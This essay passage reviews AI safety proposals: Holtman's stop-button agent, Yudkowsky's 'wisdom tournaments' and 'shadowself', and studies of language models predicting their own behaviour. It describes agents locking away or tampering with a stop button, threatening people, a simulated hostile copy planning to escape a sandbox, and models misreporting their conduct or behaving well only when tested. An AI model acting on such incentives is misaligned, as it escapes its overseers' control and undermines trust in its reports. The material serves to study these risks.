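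Holtman discusses a related failure, in which L predicts the agent's movements from a representation of its own processor and ignores the action under consideration. He therefore requires L to be right for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record. He expects that a preference for simple models, helped by random exploration, will usually produce such an L. But a stopped robot can't try random actions, so its designer has to rely on the preference for simplicity or on data from a simulator.

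Other changes require editing the imagined world directly. If the agent represents the world as a readable list of objects, a designer can add an imaginary barrier around its computer. Holtman acknowledges that a learned planning world may instead be almost a black box. In the Dreamer systems, for example, a state is a compact set of numbers, and a designer may not be able to find the ones that represent a barrier.

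### What else the falsehood changes

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Lennertz quotes, says it is harmless to accept a falsehood when one knows that its difference from the truth will not significantly affect the answer to the question at hand. For example, someone can use Newton's laws to work out where a ball will land, although the laws are not exactly true. Holtman's designs can't meet this condition, because their purpose is to change the agent's answer about locking the button away. The designer has to hope that the falsehood leaves the agent's other answers acceptable.

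A kitchen robot that plans as if nobody can stop it may put a pan of oil on the hob and go to lay the table. If someone then presses its stop button, the robot stands still while the oil catches fire. A robot with an accurate model would have allowed for being stopped. Holtman suggests that the agent could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing, but whoever writes the routine has to think of the hob.

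The delivery robot's indifference to the button doesn't protect the button either. Suppose the robot could save six minutes, worth 1 point, by taking a spare part from the button. That plan scores 101 in the false planning world, which beats starting work normally. Holtman's remedy for a similar problem with the terminal is to keep the terminal far from the agent's factory and supply spare parts near the factory.

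People cause harder problems. An agent that wants more paperclips might threaten people to make them help. Holtman points out that the threats may work better if the agent first blocks access to the button, because the imagined people behave like the real ones, who believe that the button works. The agent therefore has an indirect reason to control the button. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work on the reward terminal, imagined people attacked the agent because their terminal had no effect, which changed the real agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. He warns that giving imagined people powerful weapons, which would normally discourage an agent from starting a fight, could make an agent with such a terminal more dangerous.

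Penalties can offset some of these indirect incentives. Let B be the most that the agent could gain by tampering with its own computer, and suppose that sensors around the computer trigger a penalty of 200B. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the sensors gains at most B but carries an average penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, so the agent rejects it. In case the agent finds a reliable way past the sensors, Holtman adds a decoy button that earns more than B, with a lower penalty for approaching it. Pressing the decoy shuts the agent down, but the planning world leaves out the shutdown, so the agent should still go for the decoy first.

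### Whether accurate beliefs reach the choice

When people accept something they don't believe, they have to keep their beliefs from guiding them as usual. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter calls this gating and argues that it uses the same mental mechanisms as controlling an emotional response. For example, a lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent has to stop her belief from affecting how she argues.

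Holtman's agent needs no such effort, because its knowledge affects its actions only through the planning world. In his design, only the agent in the planning world pursues the reward, and the real agent copies its actions. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that the button stands between it and its reward, as a confusion of the two agents. He is right about the agent he specifies, because greater intelligence would make it better at planning for the planning world but would not give it a reason to plan for the real world instead.

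Knowledge left out of the planning model may still affect a working system's actions. Many planners use a learned estimate of the rewards that come after a rollout ends. If the delivery robot learns this estimate from real days, including those when someone stopped it, it will value the state after the first hour at 45 points instead of 90. Starting work then scores 55 again, and the robot locks the button away even though its rollouts leave out the button's effect. Holtman considers it straightforward to adapt such systems to his stop button, but the designer has to find every learned quantity that interrupted days have influenced.

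Telling a language model to plan as if the button had no effect would be a much weaker safeguard. The instruction is only text, and the models Yamin and colleagues tested often relied on facts learned in training even when a premise contradicted those facts.

Holtman does not claim that his designs are safe on their own. An agent may still damage the button for an unrelated purpose, because L is wrong, or through a random exploratory action. He writes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero and recommends several independent safeguards. He argues for the stop button from the diagrams, without experiments.

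He also leaves one problem unsolved. An agent may build a second machine to help it earn its reward, and it is unlikely to give that machine a stop button, because a helper that people could stop would probably earn it less reward. The limit on the agent's expected score might stop the agent before it finishes building the second machine. If not, pressing the agent's stop button leaves the second machine running.

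## Simulating a changed version of oneself

Holtman's planner imagines a version of itself that nobody can stop, so that it has no reason to protect itself from the stop button. An agent can also imagine a changed version of itself to find out how far to trust its reasoning. A doctor who has just recognised a rare disease might ask whether she would have recognised it if she hadn't happened to read about it last week. If not, she has learned that her method would miss other rare diseases, even though this diagnosis was right.

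In his 2001 design, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should systematically simulate how it would have handled a problem with less knowledge, worse reasoning or induced errors. He calls this a wisdom tournament.

### Solving a problem again with half a brain

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that much human wisdom compensates for human faults. People needed science because they tend to defend whatever side they have taken, and moral philosophy because they tend to favour themselves. An AI without these faults might never develop the corrections. He asks whether deliberately introducing errors would teach an AI habits that also protect it from unplanned errors, but he offers no evidence that it would.

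He also wants to know how an AI would cope with surprises. If its designers foresee a problem and build in a solution, the AI's success with that problem shows little about how it would handle one they missed. The AI should therefore simulate facing the problem without the solution. If the simulated version fails, the AI looks for a change that would have let it succeed. The change must not include more advance knowledge of the answer than a programmer had when she first solved the problem, because otherwise the AI could pass by storing the answer.

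Suppose the designers of a delivery robot expect some customers to give wrong house numbers, so they program it to check the name on the door. The robot simulates itself without this rule and finds that it would leave a parcel at the wrong house. Restoring the rule would prevent that mistake, but the robot would learn nothing new. A habit of looking for a second piece of evidence before doing anything hard to undo would also prevent it, and might help when a delivery date is wrong.

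People can't choose to forget a puzzle's solution after solving it, but an AI could suppress its memory of the solution and try again as often as it liked. Yudkowsky describes this as being able to "re-solve the problem with half your brain tied behind your back".

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of tournament. A cognition tournament leaves the AI's goals unchanged, so a young AI can hold one with little danger. A Friendliness tournament tests whether the AI would still be "Friendly", meaning that it would benefit people rather than harm them. The simulated version might receive false information about ethics, or even an instinct to kill. He reserves Friendliness tournaments for a mature AI that can imagine exactly what it would do if it were different.

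### The shadowself

The obvious way to hold a tournament is to copy the AI, alter the copy and run it, but Yudkowsky considers this far too dangerous when the copy may be hostile. Engineers could confine the copy to a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, but he argues that the hostile AI would still be real rather than imagined, with only one small barrier in its way.

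His argument depends on a difference between minds and most other things an agent imagines. Unlike a simulated fire, which burns nothing, a detailed enough simulation of a planner produces real plans. A good plan for escaping the sandbox works just as well even if someone else regards the planner as imaginary.

Yudkowsky tentatively offers the shadowself as his best idea for avoiding this. The altered AI's concepts and images exist alongside the real AI's but have a different data type, which labels them as described earlier. The real AI sees all the shadowself's thoughts and reacts to each as it normally would, but the shadowself can't see the real AI's thoughts. If the shadowself forms a goal such as breaking out or influencing the real AI, the real AI can notice and stop it.

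He adds that the AI should shadow only part of its personality if that is enough, and that the shadowself should know nothing about how shadowing works. The AI should also build one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad as it expects, and a second for problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever fails, the AI should give up wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently.

Some of these precautions make the simulation less informative. If the AI stops the shadowself as soon as it plans to escape, the AI will never learn whether the shadowself would have reconsidered. Removing the shadowself's knowledge of shadowing changes it in a way unrelated to the test. The data type gives only limited protection. It keeps the shadowself's conclusions from automatically becoming the AI's beliefs, but the AI still reads every argument the shadowself makes for its distorted goals, and one might persuade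 it.

### What the argument assumes

An agent can learn about its own reliability from such a simulation if three premises hold:

1. The simulated self behaves as the real one would after the same change.
2. The part of the agent that runs and judges the simulation does not share the fault under study.
3. Simulating does not change the agent in the respects it is trying to learn about.

The easiest way to satisfy the first premise is to run the agent's actual program with the change made. If the agent instead predicts its behaviour from a model of itself, the prediction is only as accurate as that model.

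No agent can run a complete copy of itself inside itself at full speed. The copy would need all the agent's memory and leave no room for anything else. Time runs out too. Suppose a decision takes T seconds, and part of it consists of running a complete copy through the same decision. At full speed the copy also needs T seconds, and reading the result takes another d seconds, so

T ≥ T + d,

which is impossible if d is greater than zero. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because, as Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, the agent that has to be simulated grows along with the simulator.

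The agent can still simulate part of itself, or run a compressed copy slowly. A copy given a tenth of the agent's computing power would need ten hours to repeat an hour of its reasoning. This delay is acceptable in a wisdom tournament, where the original problem is already solved, but not when the agent must decide whether to trust its next thought. Running the copy on a separate computer removes the delay but creates the independently running program that worried Yudkowsky.

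The second premise holds more easily for faults the agent has induced than for those it already has. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 problems wrong, eight because of a false belief and two through random slips. It then simulates itself solving them all again without slips. The simulated self shares the false belief, so it repeats the eight wrong answers. The agent finds two answers that differ, corrects them, and may conclude that all its answers are now right, though eight are still wrong. If it had removed the false belief from the simulated self, those eight answers would have changed, and the agent would have learned that they depended on the belief, but not whether the belief was true.

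The third premise conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's aims, which is for the AI to improve itself when its simulated version fails. After each improvement, its earlier results describe a version of the AI that no longer exists.

### People who predict their own generosity

People can't run copies of themselves, so they rely on a self-model. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, examined whether people rate themselves as more generous than others because they misjudge themselves or because they misjudge others. According to ScienceBlog (2001), students at Cornell University predicted what they and their peers would do in moral dilemmas. They consistently expected to be kinder and more generous than their peers, but when real money was at stake, most kept it. Their predictions about their peers were much more accurate.

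An article in The Psychologist describes a study in which 90 per cent of the eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote in the coming US presidential election. Other students, who knew only a few facts about them, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted that 67 per cent would vote, and 61 per cent did. The other students' prediction was much more accurate even though they had far less information, but an accurate average doesn't show that they knew which students would vote.

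Later work by Balcetis and Dunning suggests a reason. For example, they asked students whether they or their peers would help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, either alone or in a small group. The Psychologist reports that people correctly allowed for such circumstances when predicting others' behavior but not their own. They apparently simulated themselves acting on good intentions and left out the situation, so the first premise failed.

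This error in self-prediction is avoidable. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) found in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate.

Wisdom tournaments also require an agent to imagine knowing less, which people find hard. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias showing that people can't accurately estimate what they would have thought without some piece of information, even when experimenters tell them to overcome the bias.

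### Language models that predict a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers asked it what the second letter of its answer would be, without letting it write the answer first.

Researchers trained models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on other sets of prompts. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted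 its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

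Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, first working out internally what it would answer and then extracting the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. When asked to name the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than a simple guess, perhaps because a network can't compose a whole story before producing its first word. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a model has to predict what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step, without doing the reasoning.

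The advantage also disappeared on a question more closely related to reliability. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change an answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

Researchers disagree about what the successes mean. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no further advantage from being the same model. The paper itself accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but doesn't treat it as evidence that models are aware of how they process information.

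Whether similarity explains the result matters little to the argument from self-simulation, since a simulator can be accurate because it resembles what it simulates. But a close relative of the model could then predict it nearly as well. Resemblance also undermines the argument's second premise, even though it supports the first, because the predictor most like a model is also the most likely to share its faults.

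Other evidence of self-knowledge comes from work by Betley and colleagues, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe its behaviour. But a correct self-description isn't enough to show that a model has special access to its own state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should judge its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence for such access mixed.

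### Language models that predict their conduct

A model may be able to predict one word of its output but not whether it will lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared the predicted and measured behaviour of nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, discrimination and tool misuse. Each test covered many situations, and the researchers calculated how well predictions tracked the differences in behaviour between them. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect tracking, and 0 would mean none.

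| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
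| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to have reflected something about how AI systems behave in general but very little about what distinguished one model from another. When the models were shown the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Their predictions also favoured themselves, much as the Cornell students' did. Working from a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

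Some tests could reveal little self-knowledge because all the models found the same questions hard. But the models also did poorly on tests where they differed greatly from one another. The more advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data can't exclude a small improvement. The study also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know what it would do from one that knows but misreports it.

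These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can represent a single answer within the computation that predicts it, but that no single computation contains a tendency that spans many situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model's original training text can't contain records of its own behaviour, because the text predates the model, and that later training does little to reward it for predicting itself.

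*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar gap in everyday tasks. Fourteen models answered questions about their typical behaviour, and in 96.4 per cent of the answers they said that they openly admit their mistakes when correcting themselves. In the tasks, they did so 22.9 per cent of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since a model that usually admits mistakes could correctly give this answer every time. But open admission was the most common observed behaviour for only one of the fourteen models.

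Training can improve self-prediction, but it puts the third premise at risk. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict that behaviour. The training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Further training could correct the predictions but also change the behaviour again.

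Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had more success with narrower questions. They looked for unexpected behaviour in models and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. The mistake came from the names of two of the program's parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

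Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. The researchers don't claim that the models do this by introspection. Their method resembles a cognition tournament in which experiments, rather than the model's imagination, supply the correct answers.

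### Imagining ignorance and creating it

Christian and Mazor tested whether models could predict what they would have decided with less information. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. Most versions of each decision stated the person's race and gender, but one omitted them. The researchers could therefore compare what each model predicted it would decide without those details with what it actually decided without them.

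Stating race and gender shifted Qwen's answers by an average of 1.34 in log-odds, which changes the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 4. When the researchers asked Qwen to estimate what it would have decided without this information, the gap from the answers it gave without it grew to 5.46, a factor of about 235. For GPT-4.1, the gap grew from 3.85 to 9.24. The instruction did, however, reduce some of the models' systematic preferences between groups.

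The researchers then gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the version without race and gender. The models mostly adopted that answer, which brought their decisions closer to those made without the information than any of the instructions had. The first premise held because the copy didn't have to imagine being ignorant. A copy that only answers "yes" or "no" poses little of the danger Yudkowsky feared, though one with altered goals and access to tools might pose more.

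An agent that runs a copy of itself may still fail to make the intended change. When the models wrote the questions for their copies themselves, 18 per cent of GPT-4.1's and 65 per cent of Qwen's still contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Some questions also left out details from the earlier conversation, which the copy had not seen.

The agent may also reject a correct result. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 received verdicts from a copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's. It accepted 83 per cent of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76 per cent of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor take such differences as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. Whether or not the models knew, the second premise failed, because the bias being studied affected how they judged the simulation. Both models are now old, and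 newer ones may do better.

### Checking the simulator

An agent that can simulate changed versions of itself can compare their results to find out, without outside help, which of its conclusions depend on a particular belief, memory or skill. To find out whether those conclusions are true, or how often it makes mistakes in practice, it needs information that its simulated selves don't have.

Outsiders can check some of an agent's predictions about a changed version of itself by making the change, when that is easy, and observing the result. Suppose a delivery robot predicts that it would misdeliver 3 parcels in 100 with one camera covered. Its owner can cover the camera and count the misdeliveries. If the robot misdelivers 12 in 100, she has found an error in its model of itself that it could not have found by simulating more deliveries. She should also distrust its predictions about similar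 faults.

Nobody can safely do the same for a Friendliness tournament, because that would mean building the hostile version and letting it act. People would have to judge the shadowself by how well the simulator had predicted the effects of harmless changes, and a simulator that is accurate about a covered camera may be wrong about altered goals. Yudkowsky hopes that an AI's performance in these tournaments could eventually show that people can trust it. For that, its judges would at least need to choose the problems themselves and compare the AI's predictions with its measured behaviour wherever they safely could. Even measured behaviour can mislead them, because a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge their methods can't detect.
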